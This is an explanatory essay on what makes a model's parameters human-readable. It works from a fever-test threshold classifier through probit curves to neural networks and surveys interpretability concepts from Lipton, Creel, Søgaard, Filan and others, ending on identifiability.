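# Transparent and opaque parameterised functions: what it means for a model's parameters to be human-readable

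## Parameterised functions and the threshold classifier

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's temperature, and returns an output, such as a label or a diagnosis. The output also depends on the function's parameters, which are numbers that an automatic procedure sets from examples and that then stay fixed while the inputs vary. In some models, a person can read these numbers. For example, a doctor can say what the cut-off in a fever test stands for and predict what will happen if it is raised by half a degree. In other models, especially the neural networks behind current language and image systems, anyone who has the model can print every parameter, but nobody can say what most of them stand for. Researchers usually call the readable models transparent or interpretable, and the unreadable ones opaque, or black boxes. The difference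 affects how well people can explain a model's decisions, find its mistakes and judge when to rely on it.

### A test with one parameter

Suppose a fever test uses only body temperature. It takes a temperature x in degrees Celsius and returns "ill" if x is at or above a cut-off θ (theta), and "healthy" otherwise. A rule of this form is called a threshold classifier. Both x and θ are temperatures, and the rule needs both to return a result, but x changes from patient to patient while θ stays fixed until someone refits the test.

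With θ left blank, the rule is a template. Filling the blank with 38.0 gives one test, and filling it with 39.5 gives a more lenient one. Together, the possible tests make up a parameterised function, which is a family of functions that share one form, with each member given by a choice of parameter values. Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, an explainer of deep learning for general readers, describes the line y = ax + b in the same way. Here a and b are the blanks, and filling them with 24.578 and 3.87 gives one line, which might predict ice cream sales from the weather.

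Training is the search for good parameter values. It needs a family of functions, examples with known answers, a score, and a procedure for trying values. Suppose a clinic has records of six patients. Three were healthy, with temperatures of 36.9, 37.3 and 37.8, and three were ill, with temperatures of 38.1, 38.6 and 39.2. The score is the number of patients the test misclassifies. With one parameter and six patients, a person can do the search on paper.

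| Cut-off θ | Patients the test gets wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 36.9 or lower | 36.9, 37.3, 37.8 | 3 |
| above 36.9, up to 37.3 | 37.3, 37.8 | 2 |
| above 37.3, up to 37.8 | 37.8 | 1 |
| above 37.8, up to 38.1 | none | 0 |
| above 38.1, up to 38.6 | 38.1 | 1 |
| above 38.6, up to 39.2 | 38.1, 38.6 | 2 |
| above 39.2 | 38.1, 38.6, 39.2 | 3 |

Any θ above 37.8 and up to 38.1 classifies all six records correctly, so whoever trains the test has to choose a value by some convention, such as taking the midpoint (37.95) or a round number (38.0). A doctor who reads "θ = 38.0" therefore learns exactly how the test behaves but less about where illness begins.

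The doctor can also work out what changing θ would do. If the clinic raises θ from 38.0 to 38.5, the answer changes only for patients whose temperature is at least 38.0 but below 38.5, and for all of them it changes from "ill" to "healthy". One of the six training patients, at 38.1, is in that range, and the new test misses that patient's illness. The clinic can find out how many of last year's patients the change would have affected just by counting the temperatures in that range.

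### Two ways of adding noise

Real tests don't follow a cut-off this exactly. One option is to add a second parameter, ε (epsilon), the fixed probability that the answer is reversed. The probability of the answer "ill" is then 1 − ε at or above the cut-off and ε below it. With ε = 0.05, one answer in twenty is reversed, whether the temperature is 38.1 or 41 degrees. If the best cut-off still gets k patients out of n wrong, the value of ε that makes the records most probable is k/n. This is zero for the six patients above, and adding a seventh who was ill at 37.0 would raise it to one in seven.

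The other option is to blur the measurement. The thermometer adds a random error to the true temperature x, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards, and the test compares the blurred reading with θ. If the errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ, then

P(ill) = Φ((x − θ)/σ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative curve, an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The fraction inside the brackets is the patient's distance from the cut-off, counted in units of the typical error. With θ = 38 and σ = 0.5, a patient at 37.5 lies one unit below and has a probability of about 0.16 of an "ill" result. A patient at 38.5 has a probability of about 0.84, and one at exactly 38 has a probability of one half. Doubling σ to 1.0 leaves the value at 38 untouched and pulls the other two towards one half, to about 0.31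 and 0.69.

So ε is how often the answer is random regardless of the patient, and σ is how near the cut-off a patient has to be before chance matters. The formula ε + (1 − 2ε)Φ((x − θ)/σ) combines the two, and its curve runs from a floor of ε to a ceiling of 1 − ε.

The S-shaped curve is much older than machine learning. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) traces it to Gustav Fechner, a German scholar whose early work in psychophysics tested how well people could tell one weight from another. Fechner recognised that the same stimulus does not always draw the same response, and in 1860 he published a method for converting the frequencies he observed into positions on the normal curve. Several others rediscovered the idea over the next seventy years. John Gaddum in 1933 and Chester Bliss in 1934 made it standard in bio-assay, the measurement of how organisms respond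 to doses. Bliss coined the name "probit", short for "probability unit", and fitting such a curve to data is still called probit regression.

In bio-assay the dose is exact, and the randomness comes from the organisms, which differ in their tolerance. Under the same interpretation in the clinic, the thermometer would be perfect and σ = 0.5 would describe how much patients differ in the temperature at which they count as ill. The formula and the probabilities it returns are the same under both interpretations. The meaning of σ depends on how the data came about, and it can't be recovered from the value of σ.

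Psychophysicists still fit these curves to observers, and they can check the fitted values because they know what each parameter means. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, use the general form γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x), which has a separate floor and ceiling. Here F is an S-shaped curve in the strength of the stimulus, γ is the rate of correct guesses when there is no signal, and λ is the lapse rate, the share of trials on which the observer errs however strong the stimulus, for example by blinking. Fitting software sometimes returns a negative λ because that value fits the data best, but Wichmann and Hill reject it as nonsensical, since it implies that the observer could be right more than 100 per cent of the time. They are also suspicious of a λ above 0.06, which they say usually suggests that something went wrong in the experiment.

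In the same paper, Wichmann and Hill took an observer who completed six blocks of about fifty trials in a visual detection task, and fitted the curve before and after a single lapse on the last trial, at the strongest stimulus. With the lapse rate λ held at zero, that one error cut the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. When they let λ vary, the slope stayed at 1.062. They concede that the example may look exaggerated, because the strongest stimulus lay far above the rest, but the mechanism is general. If a curve has no lapse rate, lapses distort its fitted slope, which then no longer measures the observer's sensitivity alone. In the clinic, if a clerk recorded a patient at 40 degrees as healthy, that record would have a probability of about 3 in 100,000 under the blurred test. Refitting would inflate σ to accommodate this record, and a doctor would attribute the clerk's mistake to the thermometer.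 A parameter's meaning therefore depends partly on which other parameters the function contains.

### The same curve with different numbers

Dividing by 0.5 is the same as multiplying by 2, so the blurred fever test with θ = 38 and σ = 0.5 can also take this form:

Φ((x − 38)/0.5) = Φ(2x − 76).

The two sides agree for every temperature, so no experiment on patients could distinguish them, and a programmer could replace one with the other. The number −76 can be interpreted as the score of a patient whose body temperature is 0 °C, but that interpretation doesn't help a doctor.

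Small changes to the parameters also have different effects in the two forms. If somebody changes the 2 to 2.1 and leaves the −76 alone, the cut-off, which is 76 divided by the multiplier, drops from 38 to about 36.2 degrees. The probability of an "ill" result for a patient at 37.0 then jumps from 0.02 to 0.96. The corresponding change in the original form, from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.476 with θ still at 38, would only make the test very slightly sharper.

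A parameterisation is the way a function is written in terms of its parameters. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, advise writing the model in a form close to how the scientist thinks about the mechanism. They describe a psychometric curve by its threshold and its width, the range of stimuli over which it climbs from 0.1 to 0.9. They prefer width to slope because width is in the units of the stimulus, whereas slope is "usually difficult to interpret". For the fever test the width is about 1.3 degrees. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, make the same choice and add that threshold and width keep their meaning when the analyst swaps one S-shaped curve for another. But they measure width from 0.05 to 0.95, which gives about 1.6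 degrees for the same fever test, so even a well-chosen parameter has to be reported with its definition. Both papers rely on the judgement of experienced modellers, and neither measured whether readers understand a width better than a slope.

The choice of form can also affect training. Kuss and colleagues drew pairs of parameters at random, each uniformly between −1000 and 1000. When the two numbers were a multiplier and a constant, like the 2 and the −76, the vast majority of the curves were steep. When they were a threshold and a width, this tendency disappeared. Assuming that all parameter values are equally likely therefore means assuming quite different things about the curve in the two forms, and with little data the fits may differ.

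Statisticians have even quarrelled over a curve because of what its parameters could or could not mean. In 1944 Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, proposed replacing the normal curve in bio-assay with the logistic curve, which is simpler to calculate and almost indistinguishable from it. Cramer recounts that the establishment resisted, partly because the logistic curve had no recognised distribution of individual tolerances behind it. Since the two curves gave nearly the same predictions, this objection was about interpretation. Cramer finds it surprising in retrospect that anyone gave it so much weight.

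Some functions have parameters that are not readable in the form in which people fit them. *How we solve problems we don’t fully understand*, an essay on machine learning, gives the example of a polynomial fitted to the positions of an orbiting body. With enough terms, the polynomial can follow part of the orbit closely, but its coefficients have no interpretable meaning, and all of them change if the range of the data shifts a little. A circle through the same points would have readable parameters, namely its centre and radius. The polynomial might have only a handful of parameters, so having few parameters does not guarantee that they are readable.

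Readability also depends on the reader. A statistician sees 2x − 76 and divides 76 by 2 almost without thinking. A doctor used to Fahrenheit would want to see 100.4 instead of 38. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats a function as interpretable only relative to some user. Calling the fever test transparent is therefore shorthand for saying that its parameters, written in a certain way, are readable to people who know what a temperature is.

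### From one threshold to a network

Neural networks grew out of threshold rules. The University of Edinburgh's *Neural networks introduction* explains that each unit in early models computed a weighted sum of its inputs and returned one if the sum reached a threshold, and zero otherwise. A unit with one input, a weight of one and a threshold of 38 is the fever test. Researchers later replaced the hard step with smoother functions, because the usual training methods improve parameters through small changes and work only if those changes affect the score. With a hard cut-off, a small change usually leaves the score the same. For example, moving θ from 38.2 to 38.3 leaves the clinic's error count at one.

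A unit in a modern network multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number called the bias. It then applies a fixed non-linear function to the total, often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns zero for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A layer turns a list of inputs h into the list g(Wh + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of biases and g is the non-linear function. Without g, a single layer could compute anything that a stack of layers could.

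Two ReLU units are enough to imitate the blurred fever test:

y = ½·ReLU(2x − 75) − ½·ReLU(2x − 77).

Below 37.5 degrees both units return zero, so y is 0. Between 37.5 and 38.5 only the left-hand unit is active, and y rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Above 38.5 the right-hand unit cancels any further rise, and y stays at 1. A patient reader can make sense of every number here, mainly because a person chose them for a purpose. But changing one number can have more than one effect. Changing −75 to −74 makes the ramp start at 37 degrees, but it also raises the plateau from 1 to 1.5, which is too high to be a probability.

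Training offers no such purpose to follow. A slightly larger network appears in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Shallow Neural Networks* (2024), lecture slides after a textbook by Simon Prince. It has one input, one output and ten parameters, and with three hidden units its formula is

y = φ₀ + φ₁·a(θ₁₀ + θ₁₁x) + φ₂·a(θ₂₀ + θ₂₁x) + φ₃·a(θ₃₀ + θ₃₁x),

where a is the non-linear function and the ten θs and φs are the parameters. If the clinic trained this network on its patients, the three units could divide the rise from "healthy" to "ill" among themselves in many ways, and different settings of the ten numbers can give exactly the same curve. The network would still have a cut-off, in the sense of a temperature at which y passes one half. None of the ten numbers need be that temperature.

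Parameters are harder to read in a network with more inputs and layers. Cotra works through a network with three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Not counting biases, it has ten weights, six from the inputs to the hidden units and four from the hidden units to the outputs. If the inputs are temperature, pulse and white-cell count, a first-layer weight multiplies a named quantity, but a second-layer weight multiplies the output of a hidden unit, which is a mixture of all three inputs, set to zero if negative. The University of Edinburgh notes that hidden units are called hidden because they do not correspond to anything observed in the data. The cut-off θ was readable because x was a temperature, and a second-layer weight does not apply to any such quantity. In a network with dozens of layers, the later weights are even further removed from named quantities.

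The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random weights. It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would improve or worsen the score on some of the examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. For networks, this search is not guaranteed to find the best weights, and people generally stop it before it reaches even a local optimum. The score measures performance on the examples and ordinarily does not measure whether a weight stands for something a person could name.

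The weights are ordinary numbers in a file, and a short program can print them all. Two adjacent layers of a thousand units each have a million weights between them, plus a thousand biases for the receiving layer. Cotra wrote in 2021 that the largest networks in regular use had hundreds of billions of weights. At 500 numbers to a page, a hundred billion would fill 200 million pages. But the ten-parameter network fits on one line and is already hard to understand, so the number of weights is only part of the difficulty.

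### A statable meaning and a predictable effect

The fever test is transparent because each of its parameters has a statable meaning and a predictable effect. A parameter has a statable meaning if a person can say what it stands for in terms of the inputs and outputs. It has a predictable effect if a person can say in advance which outputs will change when the parameter changes, and in which direction. (Formal definitions such as simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out a model's output by hand, make related ideas more exact.) The cut-off θ, the flip rate ε and the blur σ meet both conditions for any doctor who has had them explained.

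A parameter can meet one condition without the other. In Φ(2x − 76), adding one to the −76 always lowers the cut-off by half a degree, so its effect is regular, but the number has no medical meaning. The multiplier 2 has a meaning, since it is one divided by the thermometer's typical error. But a doctor who raised it to make the test sharper would also shift the cut-off.

Researchers report difficulty both in stating what the parameters of large neural networks mean and in predicting the effect of changing them. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* describes these networks as relying on "parameters whose semantics is undefined". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers a popular method of studying networks, which approximates their layers with simpler functions of a different form. These approximations are hard to relate back to the weights, so they leave researchers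 unsure how to edit the weights to change the model's behaviour precisely and predictably. Both papers offer expert judgements that leave room for exceptions, since some weights in some networks may have a meaning that nobody has yet looked for in the right way.

Both conditions can also be met partially. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* counts a function as partially interpretable when the user's reasoning gives the same result as the function for only some inputs. Similarly, researchers might be able to predict a network weight's effect on medical questions, for example, but not on anything else.

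## What transparent and opaque have been taken to mean

A statable meaning and a predictable effect are properties of a single parameter, but most writers have asked whether a whole model is transparent, and they have meant different things by the word. Some call a model transparent if a person could do its calculations by hand, others if people understand how training produced it. The fever test is transparent by almost every one of these definitions. Neural networks show the differences better, because the same network can be transparent in one sense and opaque in another.

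### The whole model, its parts and its training

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that researchers called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant, and tries to separate the ideas they had mixed up. He distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, where a separate method explains the model's output after training. He considers transparency at three levels: the whole model, its parts, and the training algorithm.

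Lipton's standard of transparency for a whole model is simulatability, which means that a person could take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The fever test meets this standard because it needs only one comparison, and so does the blurred version, which needs a subtraction, a division and a look at a table of the normal curve. The network with three hidden units also meets it, even though its ten parameters are unreadable, because a patient person could finish its roughly fifteen small steps in a few minutes. A network with a hundred billion weights does not, since somebody who did one multiplication a second, day and night, would need more than 3,000 years to use each weight once. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks that, given human limits, people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude.

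Even a familiar model such as a decision tree can be too large to understand. A decision tree classifies a case by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which depends on the previous answer. A tree with twenty levels can contain about a million questions, but it uses only twenty of them for any one patient. A doctor could therefore follow a single diagnosis without being able to understand the whole tree. For this reason, Lipton suggests that there may be two types of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed to make a prediction. He also denies that trees, rule lists or linear models are inherently transparent, since a large enough one could be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

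In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a philosophical analysis of scientific software, Creel objects that following one calculation from input to output is too weak a test of transparency. A huge program might have one path that anyone can trace, such as one that immediately produces an error message, and nobody would call the program transparent for that reason. Requiring a person to trace every path doesn't help much, because there are infinitely many possible inputs, and a person needs some map of the program to know that no path is missing. In the fever test, working out that a patient at 37.5 degrees is "healthy" tells a doctor about that patient. The doctor knows the result for everyone else only because θ is a cut-off.

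Lipton calls transparency at the level of parts decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Of his three levels, this is the closest to having human-readable parameters, since it is the only one that a model can fail because of a single meaningless number. In the fever test, x is a temperature, θ is the temperature at which the answer changes, and the calculation is a comparison. In the ten-parameter network, x is still a temperature, but the weights and hidden units have no intuitive explanation, so the network is simulatable but not decomposable.

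Decomposability also requires readable inputs, and Lipton points out that this rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Suppose a laboratory supplies the clinic with a measurement labelled "feature 17", and the clinic trains a threshold classifier that labels patients "ill" at 0.62 or above. The function has the same form as the fever test and is just as easy to calculate. But nobody at the clinic can explain what 0.62 stands for, because the meaning of θ depends on what x measures, which they don't know.

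Even when a model's inputs are readable, the obvious explanation of a parameter can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes inputs such as old age. The following invented figures show how this happens.

| Group | Number vaccinated | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
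|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 old people | 800 | 15% | 20% |
| 1,000 young people | 200 | 3% | 4% |
| All 2,000 people | 1,000 | 12.6% | 7.2% |

Vaccinated people get flu less often in both age groups but more often overall, because most of them are old. A linear model with vaccination as its only input would give it a weight of +5.4 percentage points. If the clinic added age, the weight on vaccination would become −3 points. Both weights correctly describe an association in the data. A reader who took the first to mean "the vaccine raises the risk of flu" would be wrong, and couldn't tell so from the weight alone. As with the lapse rate in the psychometric curves, a parameter's meaning depends on what else is in the model.

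Lipton's last level, algorithmic transparency, is about training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new data. Anyone could follow the fever clinic's search for a cut-off, although it left a small range of equally good answers. For deep networks, Lipton wrote, researchers do not understand how the training methods work and cannot guarantee that they will succeed on a new problem.

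Lillicrap and Kording (2019) nevertheless argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that training is easier to understand than the trained network. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. The two views are compatible because a person can read the code and follow each update of the weights, yet still be unable to predict which weights training will produce or how well the network will perform.

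### Size or missing meanings

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, has asked which properties of deep networks make them opaque, and distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input produces a given output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. A doctor might give either kind of explanation for a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by mentioning earlier patients with identical symptoms who turned out to have cancer.

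Søgaard considers five possible causes of opacity in deep networks: they are large, they work with continuous values, they are non-linear, their parameters have no defined semantics, and they learn incrementally from small batches of examples in a random order. To test each property, he adds it to a model that people already regard as transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He doesn't remove the property from a deep network instead, because a network with several causes of opacity could stay opaque after losing one. He starts with small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier estimates from the data how likely each clue is in each class, then combines these probabilities.

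| Property | Søgaard's test case | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A tree or naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | A small naive Bayes classifier, which already uses them | No | No |
| Non-linearity | A small decision tree, which is already non-linear | No | No |
| Parameters without defined semantics | A small tree with a compound quantity, such as mass, at one of its nodes | No | No |
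| Incremental training | A perceptron, an early one-layer network | No | Yes, unless the order of the examples is guaranteed not to matter |

He attributes inference-opacity to size because explanations grow with the number of factors that affect the result. If a classifier labels a short film review positive, a person can explain that four favourable words outweighed two unfavourable ones. In a very long review, hundreds of words may matter, and no reader can hold them all in mind. The classifier's training remains clear at any size because each of its probabilities is a simple statistic that anyone can recalculate from the data.

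Incremental training has the opposite effect, even in a one-parameter model. Suppose the clinic starts with θ = 37.0 and goes through its six patients once. It raises θ by 0.5 whenever the test calls a healthy patient ill, and lowers it by 0.5 whenever the test calls an ill patient healthy. If the patients come in order of temperature, the test makes mistakes at 37.3 and 37.8, and θ finishes at 38.0. If the patient at 37.8 comes first and the others follow in order, the test makes only that one mistake, and θ finishes at 37.5. A doctor can read either cut-off, but can't reconstruct why the clinic ended up with that one unless someone recorded the order of the patients.

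Søgaard's most important conclusion for readable parameters is that missing semantics does not make a model opaque. He argues that people combine variables all the time. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density, so a hidden unit that combines two inputs should be no more mysterious than mass. If a unit combines so many inputs that nobody can follow it, he attributes the difficulty to size. He found no small, inference-opaque model in the literature, and offers as a bold hypothesis that none exist.

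The mass example is weak support for this. Mass has a name, a unit and a role in physics before anyone puts it in a decision tree, so including it doesn't give the tree an undefined parameter. A hidden unit that computes 0.7 times temperature minus 0.2 times pulse has a precise definition but corresponds to nothing in medicine. Søgaard's better evidence is clustering, in which an algorithm sorts cases into groups that need not match any real category. People traditionally count clustering methods as transparent, although this is evidence of how they use the word, not of how well they understand the groups.

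He is probably right about small networks by his own definition. Anyone can draw the ten-parameter network's curve and see at what temperature it passes one half, which explains fairly well, in general terms, why the network classifies some patients as ill. But that explanation comes from the curve, and the ten numbers remain unreadable. In the reverse case, a clinic keeps a million fever cut-offs, one for each combination of age, town, month and medical history. A doctor could read any one of them but could not survey them all. Size therefore makes a model hard to understand as a whole, while parameters without meanings are hard to understand individually, and large networks have both problems.

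Because Søgaard attributes opacity to size, he recommends summarising networks with much smaller models, and he accepts that shorter summaries will be less faithful. He mentions methods that can delete 95% of a network's parameters with only a small loss of performance, but this still leaves 50,000 from a network of a million. If the parameters' lack of meaning is a separate problem from size, then a person could simulate or draw a network cut to ten parameters, but those parameters might still have no particular meaning.

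Testing the properties one at a time also leaves open whether several that are harmless alone could cause opacity together. Søgaard responds that some models learn incrementally and have parameters without defined semantics, but are still transparent when small. Online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that update as new data arrive, are one example. His response covers only one combination of properties, and he acknowledges that he has no proof that size is the only cause of inference-opacity.

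### Algorithm, code and run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data used. She asks what skilled people can understand when they have full access, and sets aside cases where a company or government withholds the model.

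Her examples show that a system can have one of these without the others. Climate modellers often patch their programs with fixes that work for no principled reason, and as the patches accumulate, it becomes unclear which algorithm the program follows. Cosmologists ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and discovered coding errors only when they compared the results, so they had known the algorithm without fully knowing how the code carried it out. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which corrupts the data in ways that reading the program would not reveal.

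The fever test could also fail in this last way. Suppose a nurse connects a thermometer that reports in Fahrenheit. A healthy patient's reading of 98.6 is far above the cut-off of 38, so the test classifies everybody as ill. The doctor knows the rule, the programmer has checked the code, and θ is as readable as before, but finding the fault requires looking at that day's data. A readable cut-off therefore justifies confidence in the rule, and only indirectly in its results.

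Creel argues that a person with a small neural network's weights and an input could trace every neuron's response and predict the classification. In that sense, the person could know how the code carries out the algorithm. But they still wouldn't know why the network classified an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so the network lacks functional transparency. Creel includes both the training algorithm and the algorithm it produces under functional transparency, whereas Lipton gives the training algorithm its own level. Readable parameters contribute mainly to functional transparency, because they let a person go from a list of numbers to a rule.

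In 2018 Daniel Filan proposed that researchers should aim for something similar in neural networks, and called this mechanistic transparency. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, announced his post in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). Filan wanted tools that take a trained network and return something like pseudocode, an informal description of a program that a developer can understand without running it. The description could use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as the tools could keep breaking each step down until the pieces were small enough for someone to understand with pen and paper within an hour.

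Filan added two conditions. The pseudocode has to be faithful, meaning that substituting the pieces back in gives the original network or one very close to it. Its steps also have to be understandable. For a network with 256 layers, "apply the first 128 layers, then apply the other 128" would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help anyone understand the network. These conditions don't require any single weight to be readable. A million weights could together carry out one step that a person can name, and only that step would need to appear in the pseudocode.

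In a later forum discussion, a reader suggested some examples, and Filan broadly agreed on how to classify them. A small decision tree is mechanistically transparent, and so is quicksort, which sorts a list by splitting it around one item and then sorting each part the same way. A large decision tree can be interpretable without being mechanistically transparent, because a person can see why it gave a particular answer but can't grasp how it behaves in general. Quicksort has no trained parameters, so people can completely understand a procedure without there being any parameters to read.

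Filan also asked which kind of transparency would be more useful for finding mistakes, and imagined two chess players explaining a move. A human says she wanted to play more aggressively. A program that searches through possible moves reports that it examined 918,912 of them and chose the one with the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the human's answer was more likely to reveal mistakes about chess, but that the program's answer was less likely to have been made up afterwards and would better show how to improve the method, by looking more moves ahead.

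The main doubt about the proposal is whether large networks contain any readable pseudocode to find. Wei Dai, another participant, expected a network trained only for performance to resemble the tangled code of a superhuman programmer, with too many interacting modules for any team to understand. Filan hoped that training could reward some simple quantity that makes networks easier to understand without much loss of performance, but he admitted that the question was open. Researchers now pursue this aim as mechanistic interpretability. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as a specification of a network's computation that could be as explicit as pseudocode.

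### Doubts about the concept

With so many definitions available, some philosophers have asked whether the concept is worth keeping. Maya Krishnan's *Against interpretability* (2020) is the best-known case. In *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz write that Krishnan goes some way towards giving up the notion. She accepts that people have good reasons for wanting interpretable models, such as justifying decisions or detecting discrimination. But each of these goals can be described without mentioning interpretability, and she concludes that researchers should pursue them directly. For instance, a clinic checking whether its test works equally well for men and women can compare the error rates without looking at any parameters.

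Beisbart and Räz think this conclusion is too quick. Their first reply is that interpretability may be valuable for its own sake, because understanding is among the aims of science. They weaken this reply by noting that scientists want to understand phenomena worth studying, and a clinic's software may not qualify. Their second reply is that interpretability may be like money, which is worth pursuing directly because it is useful for so many other things. This is more convincing. The clinic that compared error rates has answered one question, whereas a doctor who can read θ can also answer questions that nobody thought of when designing the comparison. How far this extends beyond very simple models is an empirical question.

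Sullivan (2022) makes a related objection in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, arguing that a model's complexity or black-box nature does not limit how much scientists can learn from it. As Beisbart and Räz explain her view, the limit is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence about how the model relates to the thing it models. A mathematician can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing how the programmer implemented it. Sullivan also argues that a network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, can improve scientists' understanding of the disease if the link is well supported, even if they know little about the network's inner workings. The flu example supports part of her argument, because the weight of +5.4 is completely readable, but a reader still doesn't know how vaccination, age and flu are related in the world.

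Other critics keep the concept but object to how people apply it to neural networks. In 2017 a blogger who writes about investing agreed that calling networks opaque captures an important truth, but argued that phrases like "black box" and "impossible to find out even in principle" obscure it. Anyone can write out a network's decision as a long formula, with a term such as 0.79316 times one input followed by twenty or a thousand more. On this view, a network is hard to understand because, like a tax code, it contains a lot of information and its designers had priorities other than making it understandable.

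This is a good argument against the view that a network's workings are hidden. It doesn't affect the claim that the numbers lack meanings, since the long formula is just the parameters rearranged. The blogger also accepted that writing out the formula would not show that a network's parole decisions were fair. A comment under the post linked to *Effability principle* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which tries to describe the kind of understanding people hope for. Yudkowsky proposes that the more insight people have into the deep structure of an AI's thinking, the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it, which means getting it to do what they intend. One of his examples is dividing a decision into how likely the outcomes are and how desirable they are. A formula with a thousand terms gives no insight of this sort until somebody finds such a division in it.

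*Deep neural networks are not opaque*, a forum post, bases its claim on recent mathematics. It summarises a book on deep learning theory by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, who borrow methods from physics. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature, pressure and volume rather than by the position and speed of each molecule, and Roberts, Yaida and Hanin derive quantities meant to play the same role for networks. To do this, they consider all the networks that could result from different random starting weights and calculate how that collection behaves. They work out how fast each layer should learn, and warn that networks that are too deep for their width behave chaotically.

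A commenter replied that the post used "opaque" in a different sense from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whose remark about opaque matrices had prompted it. The commenter didn't see how the theory would help anyone tell from the weights whether a language model that wrongly called Geneva the capital of Switzerland was mistaken or only pretending to be. The post's author conceded that this might be right, but maintained that detecting lies requires a mathematical definition of lying, for which a theory of networks might supply the concepts.

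In Lipton's terms, the book adds to algorithmic transparency, because it helps people predict how training will go, but not to decomposability. The theory describes a collection of possible networks, while a person who wants to know about Geneva has one network with one set of weights. The gas analogy does raise the question of whether people need to read the parameters at all. Engineers manage gases well without tracking individual molecules, and people might be able to manage networks the same way if somebody finds quantities that answer the questions they care about.

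### Meaning without prediction, and prediction without meaning

Most of these definitions require a parameter to have both a clear meaning and a predictable effect, but a parameter can meet one requirement fully and the other not at all. The cut-off in the "feature 17" classifier has a predictable effect but no meaning that anyone can state. If the clinic raises it from 0.62 to 0.70, only the patients between those values get a different answer, as with the fever test. The staff can predict this without knowing whether the laboratory measured a protein or the colour of the sample.

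The opposite case is a parameter whose meaning is clear and whose effect nobody can predict. A simple model of an insect population calculates next year's population from this year's as

next = r × current × (1 − current),

where the population is a fraction of the largest possible one and r is a growth rate. Any biologist can explain what r stands for. When r is around 3.9, however, the population jumps about so irregularly that a change in the fourth decimal place of r can make the value fifty years later much higher or much lower. To find out which, one has to do the calculation. Creel notes that for some computations there is no way to predict the output except by completing them. Simulatability doesn't remove this difficulty, since a person can work through fifty lines of arithmetic for one value of r and be none the wiser about the next.

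The two properties are also useful for different things. The clinic can adjust the cut-off on feature 17 to get fewer false alarms, because the effect of changing it is predictable. But if a typing error had turned 0.62 into 0.26, nobody would notice by looking at it. A doctor would know at once that a fever cut-off of 83 degrees was wrong, because no living patient has that temperature.

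## What mathematics says about reading parameters

### When behaviour leaves the parameters open

A doctor who reads θ = 38.0 assumes that the fever test would behave differently if θ had another value. This is true if θ is what statisticians call identifiable, meaning that only one value fits the model's behaviour. The cut-off is identifiable from the test's results for all possible temperatures, but a few records can leave a range of values open, as the six patients' records did. If a parameter is not identifiable, its value depends partly on how somebody happened to write or train the model, and a reader may mistake that value for a finding.

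Identifiability can fail even in a weighted sum. Suppose a clerk copies each patient's temperature x₁ into a second column, x₂, and the clinic trains the blurred fever test on both columns. The following three formulas then give the same probability for every patient on file:

Φ(2x₁ − 76), Φ(x₁ + x₂ − 76) and Φ(5x₁ − 3x₂ − 76).

The records determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is 2. The training procedure could just as well have produced a zero in place of the −3 in the last formula, so the −3 gives a doctor no reason to think that a high second reading is a good sign. The formulas give different results when the two columns disagree. If the clerk types 39 for a patient whose thermometer showed 38, the three formulas return 0.50, 0.84 and 0.001. When two inputs are nearly equal, the records do determine both coefficients, but only weakly, and a few new patients can change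 both of them a lot while their sum hardly changes.

Lipton's vaccination example involves a different problem. The sign of the weight on vaccination depended on whether the model included age, but the data fixed the weight in either case. Lipton mentions infancy and immunodeficiency as other inputs that could matter.

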